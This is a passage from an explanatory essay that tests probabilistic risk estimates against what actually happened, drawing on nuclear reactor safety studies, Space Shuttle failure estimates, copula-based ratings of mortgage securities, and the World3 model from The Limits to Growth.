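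√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two figures is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times larger. The lower figure assumes that failures have no shared causes, so there is no reason to let it reduce the answer by a factor of 1,000. Later experience, including a test in Germany in which a shutdown system failed, suggested that such systems fail four to five times as often as the study had estimated.

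Understating the uncertainty also made the risk look smaller. One in 20,000 was a median, meaning that the team thought the true rate as likely to be above it as below it. The average of the possible rates is higher, because a rate five times the median is much further from it than a rate one-fifth as large. For the bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale that the team used,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), with σ = ln(F)/1.645

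where F is the factor of uncertainty, chosen so that the true rate has a 90% chance of lying within it. With F at 5, the mean is 1.6 times the median, or about one in 12,000. With F at 20, it is 5.2 times the median, or about one in 3,800. So a reader who agreed with the team's central estimate but trusted it less should have expected three times as many melted cores.

Industry analysts defended the estimate. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. But it agrees that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The Commission sided with the reviewers. In January 1979 it stated that it no longer regarded the estimate of the overall risk as reliable, as quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power.

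### What the study foresaw of Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, water drained out of the cooling system at more than 750 gallons (2,800 litres) a minute. But the operators saw a high water level in the tank that controls the pressure and thought the system had too much water. They turned down the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

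Rasmussen's team had anticipated much of this. They had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, though the public debate was mostly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's research and rules did not reflect this finding. The accident began with a routine disturbance, which led to a small leak, and human error then turned the leak into a meltdown.

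The team had not anticipated the misleading instruments. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) explain in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the team's estimate for a loss of emergency water did not account for inadequate control-room equipment. The American Nuclear Society reports that the plant's own safety analysis did not cover very small breaks, and that a stuck relief valve makes the plant behave quite differently from the small breaks the analysis did cover. The company that made the valve did not know that it had to close again in an accident.

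In the simple plant above, a misleading gauge is a shared cause of failure because it can lead operators to turn down every pump, however many there are. The pumps at Three Mile Island worked, but the operators turned them down for a reason that seemed good to everyone in the room. The probability of such a decision is hard to calculate from records of people forgetting to open a valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety later remarked that different ways of handling human error could greatly change the calculated risk.

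### Comparing the estimate with the record

Three accidents at commercial power plants have caused large core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues divide these by about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That gives one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate in the *Reactor Safety Study*, though the rate depends on what one counts. Roughly 430 reactors have operated in each of the twelve years since their count, with no further melt, which brings the total to about 20,000 reactor-years by 2026.

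| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years (approximate) | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Melted cores worldwide (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents since Chernobyl | 1 | 16,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

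The worldwide figure would rise to one in 3,300 if it included partial melts in older designs, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, a record of that length would have an 8% chance of including three or more, so the study's estimate was probably too low, but the record doesn't prove it. The American record alone is weaker evidence, since the chance of at least one accident at that rate would be 22%.

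People disagree about whether to pool all these reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study covered only American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction, could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, and had no Western-style containment building. Designs and training also improved after each accident. The study warned against multiplying its result by the number of reactors expected in 2000, because later reactors would probably be safer.

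But if we split the record by design and period, most groups contain one accident or none, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Analysts also choose where to split after they know what happened. Ending the early period right after Chernobyl gives that period the highest possible accident rate. If three accidents fell at random over 20,000 reactor-years, at least two would fall in the first 4,000 about 10% of the time, so the apparent improvement could still be luck. A deductive estimate was supposed to avoid this problem of choosing a reference class.

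Benjamin and colleagues defend the study differently. They think that, of the three accidents, only Fukushima came from a kind of risk analysts already knew about. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate of one in 20,000, so they conclude that the study got the known risks about right. That may be true, but Rasmussen's team had claimed to estimate the whole risk, which is what people living near a reactor face.

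### Fukushima's backups

A nuclear plant needs electricity to run its cooling pumps, so it has diesel generators in case the grid fails. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid and the generators started as planned. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, along with much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three cores melted over the next few days. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 stayed dry, and its power kept reactors 5 and 6 from melting down too.

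Twelve independent generators that each fail once in 100 demands would all fail together once in 10²⁴ demands. At the plant, a single wave disabled twelve generators because most of this equipment was on low ground or in basements. Counting the three cores as three accidents, as one row of the table does, also wrongly assumes independence, since they had the same cause.

The plant's defences allowed for a wave of at most 5.7 metres, but the tsunami reached about 14 metres. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it considered the assumptions behind the calculation unrealistic and did not act in time. As early as 1978, Lewis and colleagues doubted that earthquakes and fires contributed as little to the risk as the American study concluded.

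### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported this gap in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

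The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was a subjective estimate, not a calculation from the failure rates of parts, so it would be unfair to blame fault trees for it. Since 1969, NASA had wanted the Shuttle to be as safe as an airliner, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. NASA argued in one document that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA did keep long lists of critical parts, but the National Academies describe these as sorted by the worst effect of a failure, which does not show how likely the failure is.

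Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Probability per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman then made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so this is one surprise in 500 flights per engine, before counting the problems that engineers knew about but hadn't solved. The range safety officer, who protects the public during launches, had looked at all earlier solid-fuel rockets and found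 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that great care might reduce this rate to just below one in 100 for the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, but not to one in 1,000.

A leaking rubber seal in one of the boosters destroyed Challenger. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. A test had shown that a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed because the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it hasn't collapsed. Engineers had a mathematical model of the erosion, but they had fitted it to scattered measurements, some of them twice the predicted value. They could adjust its constants to match past flights without understanding why the damage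 varied.

In 2003 a second Shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. In all, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. If the risk of losing a Shuttle had been one in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. If it had been one in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

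### What the first flights really risked

After 30 years of flights, NASA had a detailed fault-tree model of the Shuttle that included the lessons of both accidents. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied this model to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues report that, by its estimate, the first crew in 1981 had a one in 12 chance of dying, eight times the risk that even the pessimistic engineers had estimated.

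The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because engineers did not yet know what caused most of it. If each flight had a one in 12 chance of disaster, there was only a 12% chance that the first 24 would all return safely. Either NASA was lucky or the reconstructed risk is somewhat too high.

Earlier risk analyses, made without this hindsight, came closer than the managers did but still underestimated the risk. One done before the first accident put it at one in 35, and another put it between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. In 1998, five years before Columbia, an analysis of limited scope put it at one in 234. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed analysis just before Challenger would have found only a fifth of the actual risk. Most of the rest came from the two causes that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. The analysts knew about the seals and the foam, but they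 underestimated the damage that hot gas from a seal or a piece of foam could do to the rest of the vehicle.

### Ranking the weak points

Defenders of the method say that its main use is to find the weak points in a system, which it can do even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. Lewis and colleagues took this view and told the Commission not to rely on the study's absolute probabilities but to use the trees much more widely. In one of the two reactors, the largest contributor to the risk of a melt turned out to be a problem with check valves, which let water through in only one direction. The owners of the affected reactors had dealt with the problem by 1978.

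Rankings are more robust than totals because some errors cancel out. If every failure rate is estimated at half its true value, all paths that need one failure will look half as likely as they are, and their order will stay the same. Paths that need two failures will look a quarter as likely as they are, so they can rank too low. Rankings also omit any cause that the analysts missed, and nobody who ranked the Shuttle's known risks in 1985 would have put falling foam near the top.

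The defenders also argue that the models improve as engineers add what they learn from failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later studies of five plants included leaking pump seals and links between systems that analysts had barely recognised in 1975, as well as new ways to rescue a reactor during an accident. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing an early space rocket typically halved after about 40 flights, since engineers fixed each hidden fault once it had caused trouble. The American Delta rocket started with almost no hidden risk, because its designers had replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor, Thor.

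But rockets improved so quickly because they failed so often, about 390 times in 4,378 launches up to 1999. Reactor engineers see a core melt only once every few thousand reactor-years, so they have to learn mostly from near misses. Changes to a system can also increase its risk. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the Shuttle's foam, to comply with a government directive. More foam came off, and according to the reconstruction the risk to the crew rose by about 80%.

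Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest adding a margin for unknown risks, based on how much earlier analyses missed. They estimate that the total risk at the start of a programme was about 3 times the known risk for the Atlas rocket, 10 times for the Soyuz family, and 4 to 10 times for reactors. This partly answers the objection, raised earlier about colliders, that any allowance for a flawed argument has to be a guess. The margin is still rough, because the appropriate ratio for a new machine could be anywhere from 1, as for Delta, to 10.

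### How regulators use the numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses calculated probabilities together with engineering judgement, an approach it calls "risk-informed". It grades the seriousness of many faults found by inspectors according to how much they raised the chance of a core melt. An increase of less than one in a million is green, the lowest grade. Up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything above that is red.

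In the simple plant above, suppose inspectors discover that one of the two backup pumps has been broken for a year. If a pipe had broken in that time, the chance that no backup pump would work was one in 100 instead of one in 900. Multiplying the increase, 0.0089, by the one in 1,000 chance of a broken pipe gives an added risk of about nine in a million, which is a white finding. If the pump had been broken for only a month, the added risk would be under one in a million, a green finding. The method is well suited to this use because the result depends on the difference that one known fault makes, not on the plant's total risk.

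*Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how NASA used its Shuttle model in a similar way to inform decisions about upgrades and particular flights, including a mission to the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA also expects more of such numbers than the nuclear regulator does. Companies flying astronauts to the International Space Station must keep the calculated probability of losing a crew below a limit, according to Everett and Dezfuli's *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling*. A company can meet such a limit on paper by leaving out causes of failure, so Everett and Dezfuli combine the model's result with the rocket's flight record.

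An executive order of May 2025 gave the Commission until November 2026 to finish rewriting American nuclear rules. The order calls for thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks". These could save a lot of effort on accidents that will never happen, but they also make the model depend on someone's judgement of what is realistic, such as TEPCO's judgement that a 15-metre wave was unrealistic.

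The choice matters more for newer reactors, because their calculated risks are so low. Westinghouse puts the chance of a core melt in its AP1000 at about one in two million per year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has advised caution about any figure below one in 100,000 per year, since the models may omit events. If the omitted events add a risk of one in 100,000 per year, the AP1000's true risk is about 20 times the calculated one.

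## Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before 2008, banks and rating agencies calculated that many securities built from risky American home loans were almost perfectly safe. Investors bought them eagerly, which gave lenders a reason to make worse loans, and within a few years many of the ratings had collapsed. Calculating how often a reactor's pump fails doesn't change how often it fails, but these calculations helped change how people lent. The ratings collapsed even though the calculations looked only a few years ahead, a far shorter time than those for Mercury's orbit.

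### Pooling and slicing

A bank can put thousands of home loans into a pool and sell claims on the borrowers' payments. If all the claims are equal, each is as risky as the average loan. To make some claims safer, the bank ranks them in slices called tranches. The junior slice takes the first losses, and the senior slice loses money only after the slices below it are worthless.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains this with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The bank pools them and sells two slices that each promise $1.

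| Slice | Loses its dollar if | Probability if the bonds are independent | Probability if they always default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Either bond defaults | 19% | 10% |
| Senior | Both bonds default | 1% | 10% |

The senior slice is ten times safer than either bond if the bonds default independently, but no safer if they always default together, just as a second pump gives no protection against a fault that disables both.

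Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely they are to default. According to Fitch, a corporate bond rated AAA, the top grade, has a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. The chance is 3.74% for a bond rated BBB, a middle grade, and 13.53% for one rated BB, which investors call junk. In 2007, fewer than 1% of corporate bonds were rated AAA, but about 60% of sliced securities were. The United States alone had 37,000 AAA-rated issues of sliced securities.

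### One number for all the borrowers

An agency can grade an ordinary bond using only the chance that this bond defaults, but to grade a senior slice it needs the chance that many borrowers default together. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) proposed a convenient way to calculate this with a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Li was writing about companies, and he could work out each company's chance of default from the prices of its bonds.

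His version, the Gaussian or normal copula, gives every borrower a random number from the standard bell curve. A borrower with a 5% chance of default defaults if the number is below −1.645, because 5% of the curve lies there. The numbers of different borrowers are correlated, so low ones tend to come together. For a pool of similar loans, the simplest way to produce them is

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

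where M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, Z is the borrower's own luck, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two borrowers. In a large pool the individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default depends only on M. This leads to a formula that goes back to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek:

P(more than a share x of the loans default) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

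Here p is the default rate per loan, Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645.

Suppose that a senior slice is safe unless more than 20% of the loans default, and that each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting. With a correlation of 0.05, the number inside the outer brackets is

(−1.6449 + 0.9747 × 0.8416) / 0.2236 = −3.69

and about 0.011% of the bell curve lies below that, or 1 part in 9,000. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs.

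| Correlation between borrowers | Chance that over 20% default, if each loan has a 5% chance | The same, if each loan has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 7 |

With 100 independent loans and a 5% default rate, the chance of a loss on the senior slice would be about 1 in 50 million. Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.30 makes the slice almost 400 times riskier, even though the average loan is no more likely to default. Doubling the default rate at the lowest correlation makes it more than 170 times riskier.

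Analysts therefore needed good values for both inputs, but they had little data for estimating them for risky mortgages. Large-scale lending to subprime borrowers, those with poor credit, was new. It grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there were few records of how such borrowers behave in a housing slump.

The choice of copula also matters. Li states that borrowers' separate chances of default do not determine their joint chance, and his paper lists several other copulas. Even exact data on how often pairs of borrowers default together could not show which copula is right. With a 5% default rate and a correlation of 0.30, the normal copula implies a 0.71% chance that any two given borrowers both default. A cruder model gives the same 0.71% by assuming a 9.8% chance that all borrowers have the same outcome, and independent defaults otherwise. In the cruder model,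 the chance that over 20% of a large pool defaults is 0.098 × 0.05, or about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 23 under the normal copula. The chance that over half the pool defaults is also about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 750 under the normal copula. The cruder model therefore makes a moderately protected slice look safer and a very well protected one look riskier.

The three large agencies all used versions of the copula model in their software for rating pools of bonds and other securities. Li's later slides, *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling* (2023), describe the usual market practice as a normal copula with one correlation. Li also notes that analysts first build each borrower's default curve separately from the other borrowers and the rest of the market, then join the curves.

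### Slicing the slices again

Junior and middle slices were harder to sell than senior ones, so banks pooled them and sliced the pool again. In the two-bond example, the junior slice has a 19% chance of losing its dollar. A bank can combine it with the junior slice of another pair of bonds and issue a new senior slice that fails only if both junior slices fail. If all four bonds default independently, the probability of this is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%. The new slice therefore looks much safer than the original bonds, which each have a 10% chance of default, even though it is built entirely from junior slices.

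Coval and colleagues tested how well this works when the inputs are slightly wrong. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and cut each pool into three slices. The middle slices earned the lowest grade above junk. They then put the 40 middle slices into a new pool and cut that into three as well. The table shows how the ratings change if the bonds are riskier than the analysts thought.

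| True default rate of the bonds | Senior slice of an original pool | Middle slice of the re-pooled slices |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as assumed | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| 10% | A range | Below the rating scale |

If the bonds' probability of default rose from 5% to 7.5%, their rating would fall only slightly. At 10%, the original senior slice would lose 0.01% of its expected value, and the re-pooled middle slice would lose half.

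The simulation also makes the optimistic assumption that bonds in different pools default independently. If the pools are large and similar and all depend on the same M, such as American house prices, their middle slices fail at the same time, and pooling them again gives no protection.

Many mortgage securities were slices of a pool of loans. Pooling these slices and dividing them again produced a kind of collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. By value, the share of CDOs built from other sliced securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

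### Downgrades, prices and losses

House prices fell from 2006, and borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth began to default in large numbers. Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, had put together 30 top-rated slices of re-pooled securities in 2007, and the agencies later cut 27 of them from AAA to junk. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 31% of all the slices of such CDOs it had rated, including 14% of those that started at AAA. Banks had to write off huge sums. By August 2008, the BBB slices that many CDOs were built from had fallen to about 5 cents on the dollar, according to an index of securities issued in early 2007.

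Ordinary top-rated mortgage securities, which had been sliced only once, did much better than their prices suggested. An index based on the AAA slices of subprime pools fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. But Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed privately issued mortgage securities until the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost only 2.3% on average, with the subprime ones doing particularly well. Much of the 45% fall was apparently due to investors' fear of losses or to sales by banks that needed cash.

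It is hard to tell from the 2.3% loss whether the AAA ratings were wrong. If a top-rated corporate bond has a 0.19% chance of default and investors recover half their money, the expected loss is about 0.1%, so these securities lost more than 20 times as much. Ospina and Uhlig nevertheless call the misrating modest. A rating averages over good and bad futures, and this was one of the worst housing slumps on record. Because all the loans went through the same slump, thousands of securities provide little more evidence than a single draw of M. A bad draw within a few years is much more likely if the risk was 1 in 23 than if it was 1 in 9,000, but one draw is not enough to estimate the risk precisely.

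Coval and colleagues also object that even accurate ratings don't show the economic conditions in which a security is likely to default. A company can fail through bad management in a good year, but a senior slice fails only when a great many borrowers default at once. That happens when the whole economy is in trouble and the slice's owners are losing money on everything else. Two securities with the same chance of default can therefore be very different to own.

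### Why the default rates moved

The default rate p came from statistical models fitted to earlier loans. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, built such a model to find out why these models failed. They fitted it to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000 to predict default within two years from the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate and a few other recorded facts. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default, but 13.9% did.

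One explanation for the subprime mortgage crisis is a change in how lenders worked. A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to pay a loan officer to investigate the borrower. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* lists things an officer might learn, such as how secure the borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming up. Investors who buy the loan can't check such impressions. They see only the credit score and other recorded facts, so they pay the same whether or not the lender checked the borrower carefully. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore has no reason to pay for the checking.

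Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans to investors in this way in 1997, and almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, the share of the variation in interest rates explained by the credit score and the relative size of the loan rose from 3% to almost half. This suggests that lenders had stopped using much other information. A borrower with a poor score who got a loan in 1997 had usually also satisfied a loan officer, but by 2006 a borrower with the same score often had not. The model could not distinguish between them.

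Several checks support this account. The errors were larger for borrowers who had not documented their income, for whom a loan officer's judgement matters most. When Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to such loans from the late 1990s and used it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before most lenders had changed their habits, the average error was close to zero. The model already failed on loans from 2001 to 2004, even though house prices rose over the two years after those loans were made.

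Falling prices do explain part of the later errors. The table shows by how many percentage points actual defaults exceeded the prediction.

| Loans made in | Model fitted once, to 1997–2000 | Model refitted every year | Refitted, with later house prices included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The last column uses house prices from the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known, yet about half of the error remains. Refitting every year helped, but the predictions still lagged because lending standards kept falling while the data came in. Standard & Poor's raised its predictions for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, long after those loans had been sold.

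Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a relationship observed under one set of incentives may not hold when those incentives change. This structural error is unusual because the model was roughly right when it was built. According to the 2015 version of *The failure of models that predict failure*, once investors judged loans by a short list of reported facts, lenders had an incentive to pick borrowers who looked good on the list, even if other facts counted against them.

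Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that loan sales are the main reason default models failed. They tested models on loans made between 2004 and 2016 and found that both standard statistical and machine-learning models also failed after 2008, when the private market for mortgage securities had almost vanished. In their view, the link between what a lender knows when making a loan and what later happens to the borrower's income and house value keeps changing, whoever ends up owning the loan. Training on data from both booms and slumps made the standard statistical model more stable but hardly helped the machine-learning one.

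The two explanations are compatible. Rajan and colleagues have good evidence that lenders became careless, particularly the pattern of errors across types of borrower. But Kiefer and Mayock's result means the models would probably have been somewhat wrong even if every lender had kept its loans.

### Was the formula to blame?

After the crash, journalists blamed Li's copula formula. In the *Wired* article "Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street", Salmon (2009) argued that the formula had made so many people so much money that they ignored warnings about its limits.

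The sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, took the magazine's phrase as their title and interviewed 114 people from the markets about how the model had developed and how banks used it. They report that many of the quants, the mathematicians who build models for banks, distrusted the copula but kept using it because other people in the bank relied on it to control risk, talk to other firms and work out bonuses. O'Neil (2012), in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, praises MacKenzie and Spears for drawing attention to the pressures on quants inside banks, which she thinks far too few people notice.

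On this view, bad inputs and bad incentives caused the damage, and the arithmetic partly supports it. If we put Rajan and colleagues' figures for 2004 loans into the large-pool formula and keep the correlation at 0.05, the chance that over 20% of the pool defaults is about 1 in 1,700 at the predicted default rate of 6.1%, but about 1 in 8 at the actual rate of 13.9%. With the right default rate, the same formula would have shown that such a slice was too risky for the top grade.

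The agencies had little reason to look for a higher rate. Moody's earned 44% of its revenue in 2006 from rating sliced securities, more than from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. Issuers could also work backwards from the rating they wanted. Fitch put a spreadsheet version of its model online, so a bank could try different pools and slices until one just qualified for AAA. If a model overrates some pools and underrates others, a bank that searches for the cheapest pool that passes will tend to find one that the model overrates. The errors then don't cancel out, even if the model is right on average.

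The defence of the formula is correct but incomplete, because it treats the inputs as independent of how the model was used. Investors who trusted the ratings funded more loans of the kind that the model rated too highly. Assuming a higher default rate or correlation would have made the ratings safer for a while, but lenders and issuers would have had the same incentive to look for whatever the new version left out.

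## The Limits to Growth: a computer model of the world to 2100

The mortgage models covered one market for a few years. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), modelled the whole world's population, economy and environment from 1900 to 2100. The simulated world collapsed before 2100 unless the modellers assumed that people would deliberately limit growth.

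The model, World3, grew out of work by the engineer Jay Forrester, who had used computers to simulate factories and then cities. In June 1970 Forrester spoke to the Club of Rome, a private group worried about global problems, and soon afterwards he wrote a simple world model (Hecox, 1976, *Limits to Growth Revisited*). With $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, a team under his colleague Dennis Meadows spent 18 months extending it into World3. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presented the results and has sold about 10 million copies.

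### Tanks and loops

World3 has five main quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. The model treats a quantity such as population like water in a tank, with flows in and out:

people next year = people this year + births − deaths

A larger population has more births, and the children grow up to have children of their own. Meadows and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop, and it makes population grow exponentially. Industry grows in the same way, because factories produce the machines for more factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery hold the growth back.

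The quantities also affect one another. Industry supplies farmers with fertiliser and tractors, but it uses up resources and releases pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. As the best ores run out, mining needs more capital and leaves less for new factories. Some effects take time, such as the fall in family size as people get richer, which may take a generation or two.

To understand the model, the science writer Brian Hayes translated its program line by line into a modern language. He counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and other fixed numbers (*Computation and the Human Predicament*, American Scientist, 2012). Only 33 equations describe the tanks and flows, where the change in each tank must equal what flows in minus what flows out. The others can take almost any form, so the modellers had to choose a form for each. For example, they multiplied the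 effects of food, health care, crowding and pollution on life expectancy, and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding the effects would have given very different results.

Some of the numbers were guesses. Nobody had measured how global pollution affects life expectancy, but Meadows and colleagues thought that leaving the effect out would be a bigger mistake than guessing it. They tried several curves and found that the choice did not change the general behaviour of the model. They settled on one in which pollution has almost no effect at ten times its 1970 level but does great harm at a hundred times that level.

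### The standard run and its variations

The standard run assumes that the world keeps working as it did from 1900 to 1970. Industry grows until it has used up a large part of the available resources, and then mining takes so much capital that there isn't enough left to replace worn-out machines. Industry shrinks, and so does farming, which depends on industry for fertiliser and fuel. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls for lack of food and health care. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, food and industrial output per person peak in 2015 in this run, and pollution peaks in 2035.

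The modellers then removed one limit after another. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. All the changes after the first doubling of resources begin in 1975.

| Assumption | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Recycling cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| Each unit of output causes a quarter of the pollution | Shortage of food, once all farmland is in use |
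| Each hectare yields twice as much | Pollution, because output has quadrupled |
| Parents have only the children they want | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution together |

Because growth compounds, it eventually cancels each one-time improvement. World industry was growing by about 7% a year in the 1960s. At that rate, output quadruples in 20 years, which cancels a fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output.

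Meadows and colleagues stressed that the graphs "are not exact predictions". They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will slow down and fall, without knowing how high it will go. But they also wrote that without a major change in the system, growth would "certainly stop within the next century". Hayes objects that the group denied making predictions yet made blunt statements about the future, and that Forrester advised Congress to curb investment in industry and food production.

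The model also gives no probability of collapse. In the general form from the first section, the group calculated h(x), whether the world collapses, for about a dozen sets of inputs, but never estimated p(x), how likely each set is. They also conceded that the model is valid only until growth ends, since people would surely change their behaviour once incomes began to fall. The collapse comes after growth ends, so the model is not valid for the collapse itself.

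### How long a reserve lasts

The standard run assumes that the resources available in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows, they run out much sooner. Let s be the number of years that a reserve would last at constant use, and r the yearly growth in use. After t years, people have used (e^(rt) − 1)/r times the amount they used in the first year. The reserve is empty when this equals s, which gives

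t = ln(r × s + 1) / r

With s at 250 and r at 0.04, this is ln(11)/0.04, or 60 years. The table shows the result if the reserve is five times larger or use grows at a different rate.

| Yearly growth in use | 250-year reserve lasts | Reserve five times as large lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60 years | 98 years |
| 2% | 90 years | 163 years |
| 1% | 125 years | 260 years |
| 0% | 250 years | 1,250 years |
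| −0.4% | For ever | For ever |

Finding five times as much of a resource adds only 38 years if use grows by 4% a year. Meadows and colleagues concluded from such figures that discoveries would not help for long. But in the same table, the result depends more on the assumed growth rate than on the measured reserve. The original reserve lasts longer at 1% growth than the fivefold reserve does at 4%. If use falls by 0.4% a year, the original reserve never runs out. Geologists can estimate how much ore is in the ground, but they can't measure how fast people will use it over the next century.

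The book applies the formula to 19 resources. Even with five times the known reserves, gold would have run out in 1999 and copper in 2018, but people still mine both. The book presents these dates as the result of constant growth and says that prices, new mining methods and substitutes would matter too, so it is unfair to call them failed predictions. A separate model that included these factors gave a metal like chromium a lifetime of 125 years, compared with 95 from the formula. Doubling the reserve in that model raised the lifetime to 145 years.

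### Steady progress instead of single steps

World3 has no variable for technology. Meadows and colleagues thought birth control pills, television and oil rigs affect the world too differently to combine in one number, so they represented each technological improvement as a separate change.

*Models of Doom* (1973), a critique of *The Limits to Growth* by a group at the University of Sussex, assumed instead that technology would improve a little every year, so that usable resources and the ability to control pollution kept growing. This change postponed the collapse indefinitely.

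Total pollution is output multiplied by pollution per unit of output, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs. If output grows by 4% a year and pollution per unit falls by 4%, total pollution stays the same. If pollution per unit falls by only 3%, the total doubles every 70 years. The simulated world's future therefore depends on whether progress keeps up with growth, and the modeller decides this before the run begins.

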